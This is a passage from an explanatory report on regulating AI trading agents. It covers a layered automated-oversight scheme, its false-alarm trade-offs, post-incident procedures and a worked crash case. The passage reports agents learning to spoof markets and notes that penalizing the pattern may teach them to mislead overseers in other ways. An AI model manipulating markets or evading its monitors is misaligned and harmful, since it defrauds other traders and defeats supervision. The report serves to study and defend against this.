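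Project Logos is suited to studying herding. It is less likely to reveal spoofing, because its agents decide how to divide money between investments, and spoofing depends on placing and cancelling individual orders. To study spoofing, central banks would need a simulator with a realistic order book.

Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives. For example, an agent might lose some of its reward when it makes a falling market worse. The main difficulty is that a firm that did this alone would lose profit to its rivals, so regulators would probably have to require it of every firm. They would also have to decide how large the penalty should be.

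By November the Bank was more worried about agents in general. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concluded that recent incidents had further shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. The Bank's policy committee warned that agents could amplify market moves even when each works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). That risk is the strongest reason not to rely only on checks at individual firms.

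The committee thought the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited. Business Quarter describes an October survey of UK financial firms in which 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. Those figures cover the whole financial industry, so they don't show how many agents were trading.

Breeden doubts that people can approve everything agents do. That doubt is clearly justified for agents that trade in milliseconds, so people will mainly set limits in advance and respond to alarms.

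### Would layers of automated oversight work?

Kurshan and colleagues propose using software, including AI agents, to supervise other agents. Their scheme has four layers.

| Layer | Who runs it | What it could do about spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Beside each model | The firm | Restrict or isolate the agent within milliseconds, and record why |
| Across the firm | The firm | Combine the orders of all its agents to find spoofing split between them |
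| Across the industry | The regulator | Look for patterns across firms and alert human investigators |
| Audit | Independent auditors | Check that the other layers work |

The industry-wide layer is the most valuable, because neither A nor B could see that another firm's agent was making its own agent more dangerous. An exchange already sees all orders in its own market, but not orders in other markets or firms' internal data.

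There is little evidence that the scheme works. The paper's case study only describes earlier simulations and suggests where their methods would fit, although the abstract describes it as showing the layers curbing spoofing in real time. The researchers did not run the four layers together, so nobody knows how quickly they would react or how many honest agents they would stop.

False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose three layers each wrongly flag 1% of honest sequences, and their errors are independent. If any one layer can stop an agent, the system stops about 3% of honest sequences. If all three must agree, it stops only one in a million. But if each layer detects 90% of manipulative sequences, requiring all three to agree means the system catches only 73% of them. Real detectors would share many of their errors, so requiring agreement would reduce false alarms less.

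The scheme could also create a new way for many agents to fail together. Regulators would be able to send compulsory updates to every firm's controls, and one faulty update could stop legitimate agents across the market. Kurshan and colleagues recommend using varied, independent components to avoid shared weaknesses, but they also want standard libraries of controls, and it will be hard to have both.

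The regulator's layer would receive anonymized and combined data. This protects firms' strategies but could hide whether the same party placed the large and small orders. Coded identifiers that investigators could decode after an alert would be a reasonable compromise. The law should also state that a firm remains responsible for orders the regulator's software failed to flag, so that firms can't use the lack of an alert as an excuse.

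### After an incident

A firm that discovers an agent has learned to spoof should save the agent, its settings, the data it received and the version of any detector that was monitoring it before anyone retrains or restarts the agent.

RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial change, but if an agent keeps learning while it trades, each day's change may look too small to count. The simplest solution is to stop the live agent from learning, train a copy separately, and test the copy before it replaces the original. The agent will adapt more slowly, but the firm will always know which version was trading.

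The firm then has to fix the agent. Penalizing the pattern may only teach it to mislead people in a different way, as may have happened with Byrd's steered agents. It is safer to also remove actions the agent doesn't need, such as placing very large orders, and then retest it with a new detector.

Since January 2025, EU financial firms have had to report major computer incidents to their regulator within hours. These rules cover events that compromise the security of a firm's systems, so they may not apply to an agent that learned to spoof. Its orders should instead lead to a suspicious-order report under the Market Abuse Regulation. Such reports are confidential, so other firms that use the same model won't learn of the danger from them.

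The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has produced 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. They include incident management, according to Business Quarter, but the board can't make them binding. It would be better to require firms to tell the designer and the regulator which model was involved in an incident, and to require the designer to warn its other customers.

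### Which control would have caught the running case?

Company D's own tests were the first chance to prevent the harm, and a realistic test by A or B was the next.

| When | Control | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Before D supplied the model | D's tests | Found the pattern, but D didn't mention it |
| Before A and B used it | Two copies in a market that reacts | Would probably have found the pattern and the joint effect |
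| Before the crash, if the alerts had arrived by then | B's kill switch | Would have prevented most of the fall |
| Early in the six minutes | Exchange monitoring of all three accounts | Might have limited the fall |
| About four and a half minutes in | Circuit breaker set at 3% in five minutes | Would have prevented the last part of the fall |
| The next trading day | Ordinary manipulation surveillance | Too late |

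The replays suggest that the price would have fallen 0.8% instead of 4% if B had stopped its agent before that afternoon. At $3 million per percentage point, that would have saved the other traders $9.6 million. If both alerts arrived during the crash, only an automatic control could have acted in time.

The exchange could have found good statistical evidence quickly. Suppose the agents had placed 50 large orders and 20 small ones early in the fall, and one of the large orders and ten of the small ones had traded. If order size made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about once in 230,000 trials. But large orders placed further from the market price also trade less often for honest reasons, so the exchange should have started by limiting the agents' order sizes and asking the firms to explain.

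The circuit breaker's timing assumes that the price fell at a steady rate. A breaker set at 5% would not have halted trading, because the price fell only 4%. Broker K could have blocked U's large orders with a simple size limit, but the price would still have fallen 3% without U's agent.
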